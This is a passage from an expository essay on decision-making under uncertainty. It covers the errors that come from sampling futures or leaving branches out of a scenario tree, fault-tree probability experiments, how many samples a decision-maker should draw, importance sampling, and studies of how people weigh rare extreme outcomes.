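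Testing is harder when a plan has several stages. A plan fitted to a scenario tree specifies decisions only for events in that tree, and a fresh scenario will usually contain others. The planner can solve a new problem at each step of every test scenario, but this takes a lot of computation. Defourny and colleagues (2011), in *Multistage stochastic programming*, warn that decisions can be very sensitive to how the planner builds the tree. To make testing practical, they propose using supervised learning to fit a general rule to the decisions in the tree. The rule can then supply decisions in situations that the tree does not contain.

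In the corridor paper, Defourny and colleagues try to make the decision less sensitive to any one tree. They build many small random trees, find the best plan for each and take the first action that most of the plans recommend. In their simulations, this often led to nearly optimal decisions even with small trees. A vote reduces the effect of one unlucky sample, but it does not help when most small samples mislead in the same way. If each of 100 trees contains ten outcomes of the risky option, about 90 of them contain no disaster, and the vote picks the risky option almost every time. An agent that pooled the same 1,000 outcomes into one average would correctly choose the safe option 87% of the time.

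### Solving each future as if it were known

An agent can also overestimate expected utility by sampling complete futures, finding the best actions for each one separately, and averaging the results. This assumes that the agent will know which future it is in before it acts. In the corridor there are 27 possible sequences of random shifts. If the robot knew the sequence in advance, it would go right when the shifts would help it reach cell 6 and left otherwise. The probability-weighted average of the 27 best results is 2.03, compared with 1.50 for the best plan without foresight. The calculation includes every possible future, so the difference is not due to sampling error and drawing more samples would not remove it.

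Assuming foresight also makes information look worthless. Suppose the agent choosing between the safe and risky options can again pay 1 to test for disaster. It samples 100 futures and gets the disaster once. The best action is to take the risky option for 12 in 99 of them and to play safe for 5 in the other, for an average of 11.93. The test is never the best action, because in a future the agent already knows, testing only lowers the payoff by 1. If the agent takes the action that is best in most futures, it chooses the risky option, worth 1.88, over the test, worth 10.93.

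The agent can avoid this mistake by fixing its first action and averaging that action's value over all the futures. Each option then gets its correct value, and the agent buys the test. However, the mistake returns if the agent can wait until tomorrow to decide. Waiting without a test is worth 5, because tomorrow the agent will know no more than it does today. But if the agent assumes it will have foresight for every decision after the first, it values waiting at 11.93 and prefers it to the test. Tomorrow it can make the same calculation and wait again.

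Stochastic programming prevents this with what Defourny and colleagues call non-anticipativity constraints. If two scenarios are identical up to some point, the plan must make the same decisions in both up to that point. A scenario tree enforces this automatically, because the shared part of the two scenarios is a single path with one decision at each node.

The protection depends on how the tree branches. If a sampled tree has many successors at the first step but only one at each node after that, the plan can exploit each later future as if the agent knew it was coming. The agent can see value in gathering information only if the tree has at least two successors wherever that information could change its choice.

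## What is lost when branches are left out

The biases described in the last section come from choosing among estimates. A single estimate can also be wrong because the tree used to compute it is missing branches. An agent may leave branches out on purpose to save work, a random sample may miss them by chance, or whoever listed the futures may have overlooked them.

### The size of the error

Suppose the omitted branches of an option have a total probability of *m*, which is called the missing probability. Let *K* be the average utility of the branches the agent keeps and *O* the average utility of those it omits, both weighted by probability. The correct expected utility is (1 − *m*)*K* + *mO*. If the agent rescales the kept probabilities so that they sum to one, its estimate is *K*, and the error is

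*K* − [(1 − *m*)*K* + *mO*] = *m*(*K* − *O*).

The error is therefore the missing probability times the difference between the average utility of the kept branches, *K*, and that of the omitted ones, *O*. For the risky option from the first section, the omitted disaster has probability 0.01, *K* is 12 and *O* is −1000. The error is 0.01 × 1012 = 10.12, which is the gap between the estimate of 12 and the correct value of 1.88.

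Omitting a good branch has the opposite effect. A research project that loses 1 with probability 0.95 and earns 100 with probability 0.05 is worth 4.05. An agent that leaves out the rare success values the project at −1 and turns it down.

If the agent instead assigns a value *v* to the omitted part, the error is *m*(*v* − *O*). This guess is more accurate than rescaling if *v* is closer to *O* than *K* is.

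### When the omission does no harm

How small *m* must be depends on the stakes. The agent that compares the risky option with a certain 5 still chooses correctly if *m*(*K* − *O*) is less than *K* − 5, which is 7. With a possible loss of 1,000, *m* must be below 0.69%, the same limit as in the first section. The limit is 6.25% with a loss of 100 and 0.007% with a loss of 100,000. An agent therefore cannot use probability alone to decide which branches to drop.

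The error is also small if the omitted branches have about the same average value as the kept ones, even when the omitted branches hold nearly all the probability. This is why a thousand draws from a million equally likely states gave an accurate average in the section on random sampling.

Omitting a branch also does no harm to a comparison if it has the same probability and the same outcome under every option. Suppose a retailer expects one site to earn 120 and another 130, but has left out a war that would cause a loss of 1,000 at either site. If the war has probability 0.1, the correct values are

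0.9 × 120 − 100 = 8

0.9 × 130 − 100 = 17

and the second site is still better. Including the war multiplies the difference between the sites by 0.9, so it cannot change their order, however terrible the war would be. It does matter if the retailer can also put the money somewhere that earns 20 whether or not there is a war. That option looks far worse than either site when the war is missing from the tree, and it is better than both when the war is included.

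### Pruning unlikely branches on purpose

Oil companies face decision trees too large to search in full. *Dynamic Decision Making for Graphical Models Applied to Oil Exploration* (Martinelli, Eidsvik and Hauge, 2011) considers a company that can drill sites one at a time. Each well is dry or finds gas or oil, and the result changes the probabilities at other sites. After each well, the company chooses the next site or stops. There are on the order of 10⁴ scenarios with six sites and 10¹⁵ with 25.

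One proposal for reducing the work is to stop examining a branch when its probability falls below a threshold. The program then gives the branch a rough value instead of deleting it. This value could be the sum of the expected profits at the remaining sites, leaving out any site where the company expects a loss. The error is then *m*(*v* − *O*), so it depends on how accurate the rough value is.

This rough value can be a very poor estimate of a whole problem, because it ignores what the company would learn from each well. In a test with six sites, it was 0.63 when the correct value was 4.96. It worked much better as a substitute for distant parts of the tree. A strategy that looked one well ahead, used rough values after that and planned again after each result earned 4.89 on average and took 0.43 seconds to calculate. Looking two wells ahead earned 4.95 and took 3.52 seconds, compared with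 85.6 seconds for the exact solution. Martinelli and colleagues do not report separate results for pruning by probability, so these figures are only indirect evidence for it.

Pruning is fairly safe in this example because the value of what follows any well is limited. It is at least 0, because the company can stop at any time, and at most 34, the total if every site gave its best result. If the pruned branches have a total probability of 1%, using a rough value between 0 and 34 for them changes the estimate for the whole field by at most 0.34. This limit on the error does not hold if the pruned branches include a loss that the agent cannot escape by stopping.

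The total probability of the pruned branches can be large even when each of them is very unlikely. Suppose every well has three equally likely results. Each path through seven wells then has a probability of about 0.05%, so a threshold of 0.1% prunes every path by the seventh well, and the missing probability is 100%. In a deep tree, a threshold therefore works much like a horizon, and the rough values determine most of the result.

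### Missing a branch by chance

Each independent draw misses a branch of probability *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a risky option has a 1% chance of disaster and an agent's sample misses that branch, the agent will take the risky option.

The agent can also choose wrongly when the disaster does appear in the sample but appears too seldom. Suppose it takes the risky option whenever the sample average is above 5, the value of the safe one. Each disaster in the sample lowers the average by 1012/*k*, so the number of disasters it takes to bring the average below 5 depends on the size of the sample:

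| Draws | Chance that the sample contains no disaster | Most disasters with which the risky option still looks better | Chance of wrongly choosing the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 144 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 145 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 6 | 0.13 |

An extra draw can make a wrong choice more likely. With 144 draws, one disaster lowers the average by 7.03, which is just enough to make the agent play safe. With 145 draws, one disaster lowers it by 6.98, which is not enough, so the agent needs to see two. The extra draw raises the chance of a wrong choice from 0.24 to 0.57. The chance then falls until 290 draws, when the agent needs to see three disasters and the chance jumps again.

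This doesn't mean an agent should stop at 144 draws. If the disaster had a probability of 0.5%, the risky option would be the right choice. An agent with 144 draws would wrongly reject it 51% of the time, and an agent with 145 draws only 16%. The agent doesn't know the probability in advance, so it can't tell whether the extra draw will help or hurt.

The sample average is still unbiased. With ten draws, the few samples that contain a disaster give an average estimate of about −94, which offsets the many estimates of 12. But an agent that makes the decision once has only one sample, so no other samples offset its error.

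### What a sample tells about the branches it missed

A sample can be used to estimate the total probability of the outcomes it missed. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If an agent draws 200 successors and 12 kinds appear exactly once, it estimates that the kinds it has not seen have a total probability of 12/200, or 6%.

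To see why this works, take an outcome with probability *p*. It appears exactly once in *k* draws with probability *kp*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1). Dividing by *k* and adding up over all outcomes gives the expected value of the estimate:

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1).

Each term is an outcome's probability multiplied by the chance that *k* − 1 draws miss it. The sum is therefore the expected missing probability after *k* − 1 draws, which is almost the same as after *k* draws.

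The agent can use the estimate to test a decision. Suppose the 200 draws describe possible results of a contract, the kinds of result that appeared are worth about 50 on average, and the alternative to the contract is worth 45. If the missing 6% of probability has an average utility of *O*, the contract is worth 0.94 × 50 + 0.06 × *O*, which is above 45 as long as *O* is above about −33. The agent then must judge whether the results it hasn't seen could be worse than that on average.

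The Good-Turing estimate works best when there are many rare outcomes, because its errors for individual outcomes then tend to cancel. It helps little with the risky option, which has only one rare outcome. If 100 draws contain no disaster, no outcome has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero although the missing probability is 1%. If they contain one disaster, the estimate is 1% although nothing is missing. The estimate also depends on which successors the agent counts as the same. If it treats every small difference as a new outcome, nearly every draw is unique and the estimated missing probability is close to 100%.

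An agent that is worried about one particular kind of loss can ask a narrower question. If it has seen no such loss in *k* draws, how likely could the loss still be? A loss with probability *p* stays out of the sample with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The agent can exclude, at 95% confidence, every *p* for which this is below 0.05. The largest probability it cannot exclude is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*),

which is close to 3/*k* when *k* is large. This limit is 26% after 10 draws without a loss and 2.95% after 100. After those 100 draws, the sample average for the risky option is 12, but a disaster probability of 2.95% would make the option worth −17.9.

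The agent needs 432 draws without a disaster to rule out, at 95% confidence, a disaster probability above the 0.69% limit. If the true probability is 1%, a sample of that size will contain no disaster, and so mislead the agent, only 1.3% of the time. The 95% describes how often the test works, not the probability that the option is safe. To find that probability, the agent would also need to know how likely a disaster seemed before it drew the sample.

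Neither calculation limits how bad the unseen branches might be. The figure of 432 draws is for a disaster with a loss of 1,000. If the loss were 100,000, the agent would need about 42,800 draws without a disaster, and if the loss had no known limit, no number of draws would be enough. An agent can deliberately draw rare branches more often, as the next section explains, but it first needs some idea of which branches have large losses.

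People sometimes take the worst outcome they have seen as a limit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in a 1962 study of people living on flood plains that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty of improving flood control to people's inability to picture a flood that had never happened.

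### The car that would not start

When people list possible futures from memory or from a diagram, the missing branches are not random. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such gaps, using a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into categories, and engineers use them to assess the safety of complex systems such as nuclear power stations.

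The full diagram's six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh category was called "all other problems". One group of students saw this version, and two other groups saw diagrams that left out three of the six main branches but kept "all other problems". The instructions told all the students that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category.

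Students who saw a shortened diagram should have moved the failures from the removed branches into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the average estimates, shown here as percentages of all starting failures:

| Category | Full diagram (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
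| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the second column, "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, the original figure plus the three removed branches, but it only reached 14.0%. The students assigned most of the missing failures to the three branches they could still see. In the third column, the estimate for "all other problems" was 22.7% instead of 61.1%.

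Suppose a repair costs 100 if the problem is on a listed branch and 300 if it is not. With 46.8% of failures off the list, the formula at the start of this section gives an average cost of about 194. Someone who knows both costs but thinks only 14% of failures are off the list expects to pay 128, and this error could affect their decision.

A second study gave the same result, and people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving out branches therefore lowered their estimate of the total risk and also changed how they divided it among causes.

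The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group's estimate for "all other problems" was 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. But the mechanics moved about 41% of the removed probability to "all other", while the students who saw the same diagram moved only 16%. Experience seems to have helped, although the groups of mechanics were small.

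Experts can leave out an entire branch when they assess a real system. According to Slovic and colleagues, engineers in 1980 usually did not calculate the probability that a new dam would fail, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. If the harm from a failure were more than 299 times the benefit of a dam that held, leaving out that branch would make a dam look worth building when it was not.

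Memory also affects which branches get listed. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, estimated how many people died each year from 41 causes. The participants judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated dramatic causes like tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated common, undramatic ones like diabetes and stroke. Two newspapers had a similar bias and printed about three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. A list drawn from memory is therefore likely to include the vivid dangers and omit some of the ordinary ones.

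### Why "everything else" gets too little weight

Support theory explains these results by how people evaluate descriptions. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the formula. Each description *A* has a level of support *s*(*A*), which represents the strength of the evidence for it. If either *A* or *B* must be true, but not both, the judged probability of *A* is

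*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

The theory assumes that a general description has no more support than a list of the specific possibilities it covers, and usually has less. Reading the list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make each one seem more important. "All other problems" is a general description, so the starting and ignition systems lose support when the diagram no longer lists them.

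The car experiment allows a rough check. Brenner and Koehler measure the loss of support by a weight, which is the support for the general description divided by the total support for its parts, so a weight of 1 means no loss. If the students' estimates for the full diagram represent levels of support, the weight of "all other problems" is 0.19 for both shortened diagrams, although each left out different branches. For the mechanics it is about 0.35.

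The same effect inflates the total when people estimate probabilities separately. Brenner and Koehler give the example of five films nominated for an Oscar. When someone judges the chance that one film will win, they combine the other four into "some other film", and those four lose support. If people judge each film in turn, the five probabilities usually add up to more than 100%. When people compare two specific possibilities, the probabilities typically add up to 100%, so the excess does not come from a general preference for whatever they are asked about.

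Alternatives tend to lose more support when the possibility under consideration is more convincing. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment with five suspects in a murder. Adding evidence against all five made their judged probabilities of guilt add up to even more than before. Brenner and Koehler suggest that people considering a strong suspect are less likely to go through the case against each of the others. Similarly, if planners make a few futures more convincing by describing them in detail, they may give even less weight to the futures they left out.

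Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other explanations for the car experiment. People may not think of causes that the diagram leaves out, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. In their five studies, estimates depended on how the possibilities were divided up. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

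Starting from equal probabilities cannot fully explain the car experiment. The shortened diagrams had four categories, so each would start at 25%. The correct figures for "all other problems" were all well above that, so people who adjusted upwards too little should still have ended above 25%. Their estimates were 14.0%, 22.7% and 21.5%. Some of the missing causes probably did not occur to people at all.

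### Searching outside the search area

Assigning too little probability to the futures left out can delay the discovery that a plan is wrong. When someone gets lost in the wilderness, search planners mark out an area on a map, divide it into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also assign a probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, writes that the most common reason for failing to find a lost person in a reasonable time is that the person had left the search area and the planners did not extend it soon enough.

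Hill gave 32 experienced search and rescue workers a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. On average, they put the probability that he was outside the search area at 17%. Half of them then estimated probabilities for five segments of the area, and the other half for five routes by which he could have left it. When they estimated the overall probabilities again, those who had considered the routes raised their average probability that he was outside the area from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%.

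The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 people gave a higher probability to the possibility they had just examined in detail. Listing ways a plan could be wrong therefore had a much weaker effect here than removing branches did in the car experiment. Because the case was fictional, the study also cannot show which estimates were more accurate.

Each time planners search the area and find nothing, they raise the probability they assign to the rest of the world. Suppose each search of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. If the planners start with 17% for the rest of the world, this rises to 62% after three unsuccessful searches. If they start with 5%, they need five searches to reach about the same level. At 12 hours per search, the hunter waits another day if they start with the lower figure.

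## How many futures to sample, and which ones

An agent can lower its chance of missing an important branch by drawing more successors, but each draw takes time it could use to act or make another decision, so it needs a rule for when to stop. It can also draw some branches more often than they would occur, which can help much more than a larger sample when there is a risk of a rare disaster.

### What one more sample is worth

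Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculate how many samples an agent should draw if their only cost is time. In their basic model, the agent chooses between two actions, and in each possible state of the world one is right and the other wrong. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel wants the one with less traffic. Given what the agent knows, the better action is right with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5. An agent that worked through every possibility would always choose that action. This agent instead draws *k* possible states at random, according to its beliefs, and chooses the action that is right in most of them. If *q* is the chance that the majority favours the better action, the agent is right with probability

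*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

Extra samples make little difference if *p* is close to 0.5, because even the better action is then hardly better than a guess. They also make little difference if *p* is close to 1, because the first sample almost always gives the right answer. They help most when *p* is around 0.7. The agent doesn't know *p*, so Vul and colleagues average over all values from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. For an odd number of samples, the average accuracy works out at 3/4 − 1/(4(*k* + 2)):

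| Samples | Average accuracy | Largest loss of accuracy at any value of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 points |
| 1 | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 70.0% | 8.7 points |
| 5 | 71.4% | 7.1 points |
| 9 | 72.7% | 5.4 points |
| No limit | 75.0% | 0 |

The first sample closes two-thirds of the gap between guessing and the best possible accuracy, and the next eight together add only six percentage points. Estimating a probability takes far more samples than choosing an action. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of a probability to within 1/50.

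Suppose the agent has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each right answer earns 1. If it guesses, it makes 100 decisions and earns 50 on average. If it draws one sample before each action, and a sample also takes a second, it makes only 50 decisions. It could not earn more than 50 even if it were right every time, so it should guess.

More generally, if an action takes *r* times as long as a sample, drawing *k* samples makes each decision take 1 + *k*/*r* times as long. The agent should choose the *k* that gives the highest average reward divided by this time:

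| Time to act ÷ time per sample | Best number if a mistake costs nothing | Best number if a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 31 |

When mistakes have serious consequences, the best number of samples is roughly the square root of the ratio of the time a trial takes to the time a sample takes. Sampling must therefore become 100 times as fast before it is worth drawing ten times as many samples. Vul and colleagues speculate that a ratio near 10 is reasonable for laboratory experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds.

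The result holds in several variations of the model. An agent that stops as soon as one action has a clear lead draws about the same number of samples on average. With as many as 32 actions to choose from, one sample is still best over a wide range of effort per sample, although the best number rises faster as that effort falls. If the agent chooses a quantity, such as how hard to throw a ball of paper at a bin, careful aim is worthwhile only when the throw is neither very easy nor nearly impossible.

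### Whether people sample this way

People seem to use very few samples when they predict everyday quantities. In one study, people estimated how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied as much as they would if each person had thought of only one or two cakes.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that a person who uses only a few samples is not approximating the ideal calculation at all. They would have accepted about 20 samples per person as a version of that calculation, but they considered an account with two samples "qualitatively distinct". Vul and colleagues reply that the ideal calculation is too large for anyone to carry out, that sampling is a standard way to approximate it, and that one or two samples may be the best number when the time spent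 sampling is taken into account.

This reply defends people's choices better than their beliefs. Someone who has thought of one cake may guess sensibly but has no idea how much baking times vary. The data also do not show whether people know the full range of baking times and draw only a few samples from it, or have come across few cakes. Vul and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because two guesses by the same person become less alike as more time passes between them. If each person had a fixed set of mistaken beliefs, the guesses should stay equally alike.

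If people choose the number of samples sensibly, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 published studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They inferred the number of samples from how consistently people chose the more likely outcome, and found a correlation of 0.61 between this number and the money at stake (both on logarithmic scales). But the inference assumes that people sample, and people who just took more care when they could earn more would produce the same correlation.

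### How far ahead each sample should look

*Some and Done?* (Chen, Jensen and Mattar, 2024) extends the model to actions whose effects unfold over several steps. The agent chooses the first action, chance determines every later step, and each state along the way adds a reward. The agent runs rollouts of each action in turn and takes the action with the highest average total reward. When acting takes as long as 20 rollouts, the agent earns the most reward per unit of time by running only a few rollouts per decision. Running more than ten is worthwhile only when each rollout takes little time and the tree is deep.

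They also let the agent cut its rollouts short, and compared different depths with the same total number of simulated steps. Short rollouts did better when the agent could simulate only a few steps, and long ones when it could simulate many.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are two actions, each leads to a future of four steps, and every state after the action has three equally likely successors. The average rewards of the states vary with a standard deviation of 1, and luck adds a further variation of the same size on each visit. The agent's chance of picking the better action is then:

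| Steps simulated per action | One-step rollouts | Four-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79% | 72% |
| 120 | 80% | 88% |

Every future that follows an action passes through the same first state, so that state's reward counts in full. Only one of the three possible second states will occur, and differences between them partly average out. The first step therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the actions' values. With a budget of 12 steps, an agent can run twelve one-step rollouts, which measure the first reward well, or three four-step rollouts, which estimate the value of the whole future poorly. With 120 steps, one-step rollouts measure the first reward almost exactly, and running more of them gives no information about later rewards.

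This advantage depends on futures with the same early steps having similar total rewards. When Chen and colleagues gave every endpoint an independent reward, the agent needed many more rollouts and earned much less reward per unit of time as the tree became deeper or wider. Their agent also makes only one choice. They expect an agent that also made later choices would need more rollouts, because each improvement in its later plans would outdate its earlier rollouts.

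In 2012, Quentin Huys and his co-workers found that people planning several steps ahead stop considering a branch after a large loss, according to Chen and colleagues. This pruning saves effort, but it can make people miss a larger gain further along the branch.

Chen and colleagues suggest that some of this behaviour could come from doubt about reaching the gain. In their example, an action loses 10 immediately and gains 15 later. Suppose the gain is three moves away, and the agent misses it if any move fails. If each move has a 5% chance of failing, the action is worth −10 + 15 × 0.95³ = 2.9. If the chance is 15%, the action is worth −0.8, and an agent that examined the whole branch would also choose to do nothing.

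Doubt of this kind works like a discount factor, and in Huys's experiments ordinary discounting explained only part of the pruning. People discounted outcomes after a large loss more steeply than other future outcomes. Chen and colleagues think that uncertainty that grows with depth might explain the difference. But such uncertainty would also affect branches without a large loss, so it seems unlikely to explain the extra pruning by itself.

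### When one mistake is ruinous

In the model of Vul and colleagues, all mistakes are equally bad, so the action that is right most often also has the highest expected utility. But in the first section's example, the risky option has a lower expected utility than the safe one (1.88 versus 5), although it usually turns out better.

An agent that draws one outcome of the risky option will take that option 99% of the time and earn 1.91 on average. If it tossed a coin instead, it would earn (5 + 1.88)/2 = 3.44 on average. As the section on overvalued options showed, it earns 2.18 on average with ten draws and 3.86 with a hundred. A small sample is therefore worse here than tossing a coin, and a hundred draws are worth the extra time only if acting takes more than 800 times as long as drawing one outcome.

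The argument for quick decisions also assumes that the agent can keep making them. If the disaster ends the series, an agent that draws one outcome before each decision has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions, so the time it saves is of little use.

Vul and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with Russian roulette, where one of a revolver's six chambers holds a bullet. A player who imagines only one or two outcomes will probably not imagine the bullet. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), calculate that a player would need 51 random samples to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. They also suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, in which case a rider would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even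 chance of considering death at all.

Vul and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid such mistakes by sampling high-stakes possibilities more often than they occur. Statisticians have a method for doing this without distorting the estimate.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the agent chooses how often to draw each branch and then corrects for its choice. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that outcome *x* will occur, *q*(*x*) the probability with which the agent draws it, and *u*(*x*) its utility. After *n* draws *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the estimate of expected utility is

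(1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

The agent weights each draw by *p*/*q*, so an outcome that it draws ten times too often counts for a tenth as much each time. On average, each outcome therefore contributes *q* × *u* × *p*/*q* = *pu*, which is its share of the expected utility. The estimate is unbiased as long as the agent has some chance of drawing every outcome that could affect the sum.

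Suppose the agent draws the disaster in the risky option half the time, instead of 1% of the time. Each draw then gives one of two weighted values:

disaster: −1000 × 0.01/0.5 = −20

good outcome: 12 × 0.99/0.5 = 23.76

Their average is 1.88, the correct value. The variance of a single draw (the square of its standard deviation) is about 480, compared with about 10,140 under ordinary sampling. The agent therefore needs about 1,800 draws, instead of 39,000, to be 95% confident that its estimate is within 1 of the correct value. With 100 draws, its chance of wrongly taking the risky option falls from 37% to 7%.

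A bad choice of *q* can make the estimate worse. If the agent draws the disaster only 0.1% of the time, each disaster it draws counts as −10,000 and the variance rises to about 100,000. If it never draws the disaster, its estimate is always 11.88, as it would be if it left the disaster off a list of futures.

The agent also needs to know the weights, which depend on how much more often its simulator produces disasters than they occur in reality. For example, an engineer could simulate floods at 50 times their normal frequency and give each simulated flood a fiftieth of its usual weight. The method is useful when a disaster can take many forms. With only two outcomes and known probabilities, the agent could calculate the expected utility directly, without sampling.

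### Imagining extreme outcomes

Lieder and colleagues propose that people do something similar when they imagine what could happen. In their theory, called utility-weighted sampling, the chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to

*p*(*x*) × |*u*(*x*) − *ū*|,

where *ū* is the average utility the person expects. A possibility therefore comes to mind more often if it is likely or if it is far from average. Lieder and colleagues derive this formula by asking which *q* gives the smallest variance for a given number of samples. Ideally *ū* would be the option's true expected utility, which the person is still trying to work out. They suggest that people use the average from similar past decisions, or zero if they have nothing to go on.

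If a gamble has two different outcomes, the ideal *ū* makes them equally likely to come to mind. For the risky option, the good outcome has an importance of 0.99 × (12 − 1.88) = 10.02, and the disaster has the same importance, 0.01 × (1000 + 1.88) = 10.02. The person would therefore imagine the disaster half the time, as in the importance sampling example.

Lieder and colleagues use a version of the method that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws. This self-normalized version works even if the person knows only the relative sizes of the weights, but it is biased in small samples. With a single draw, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the utility of the imagined outcome. A person who imagines the disaster half the time gets −1000 half the time and 12 otherwise, for an average of −494. With two draws the average is −246, and with ten it is −1.9, still below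 the correct 1.88. A person who imagines only one or two outcomes will therefore often greatly exaggerate the danger, and might give up hundreds to avoid a risk worth about 10.

The exaggeration does less harm when the person only has to choose between two options. They then imagine outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability times the size of the difference it makes between the options. Each imagined outcome gets a weight inversely proportional to that difference, which exactly cancels the difference's size, so each outcome counts as one vote for whichever option does better in it.

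For example, the risky option is better than the safe one by 7 in the good outcome, so that outcome's importance is 0.99 × 7 = 6.93. The safe option is better by 1005 in the disaster, so the disaster's importance is 0.01 × 1005 = 10.05. The person therefore imagines the disaster 10.05/(6.93 + 10.05) = 59% of the time, and each time votes for the safe option. With enough votes, this rule always leads to the right choice, here the safe option, because the difference between the two importances, 3.12, is also the difference between the options' expected utilities. Nine imagined outcomes give the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 9% for nine ordinary samples.

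The same bias can lead someone to refuse a risk worth taking. If the disaster had a probability of 0.5%, the risky option would be better, but a person who imagined one outcome in this way would think of the disaster 42% of the time and choose the safe option. With one ordinary sample, they would make that mistake only 0.5% of the time.

### Evidence that people overweight extremes

To test whether people overestimate extreme events, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, the rank correlation between extremity and overestimation was 0.46. People overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and fatal accidents by a factor of 35, but underestimated the number of people who had moved home by 52%.

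But the extreme events were also rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between extremity and frequency. People tend to overestimate how often rare events of any kind occur, so either extremity or rarity could explain the overestimates in this study. Lieder and colleagues therefore turned to experiments by Christopher Madan and his co-workers, who gave extreme and moderate outcomes the same frequency. Participants repeatedly chose between doors that added or subtracted points. One door gave 40 points or nothing with equal chances, and another took away 40 points or nothing. People overestimated how often the extreme outcomes occurred, and those outcomes also tended to come to mind first.

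The theory's predictions of choices are less accurate. With about four imagined outcomes per decision, the theory predicted that people would choose the risky door in 54% of the trials with gains and 36% of those with losses. The actual figures were 45% and 35%. In a second experiment, it predicted 60% and 31%, and the actual figures were 55% and 14%.

Lieder and colleagues also tested the theory on 60 choices between described gambles from a forecasting competition. The theory's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a standard version of prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh gains and losses. A version of prospect theory that allowed for randomness had a smaller error, 0.012, as did the competition's winning model, at 0.013. The designers of those two models fitted them to known patterns of behaviour, whereas Lieder and colleagues derived their theory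 from an argument about how to use a few samples well.

### Choosing from experience

People who learn about a gamble by trying it seem to show the opposite bias. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave choices between gambles to 100 students. Half of them read a description of the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see a random outcome. They then chose one button for a single draw with real money. Each student faced three of six problems:

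| Option with the higher average | Other option | Chose the higher average after reading | Chose the higher average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 80% | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 4 with probability 20% | 3 with probability 25% | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for certain | −32 with probability 10% | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for certain | −4 with probability 80% | 28% | 56% |
| 32 with probability 10% | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
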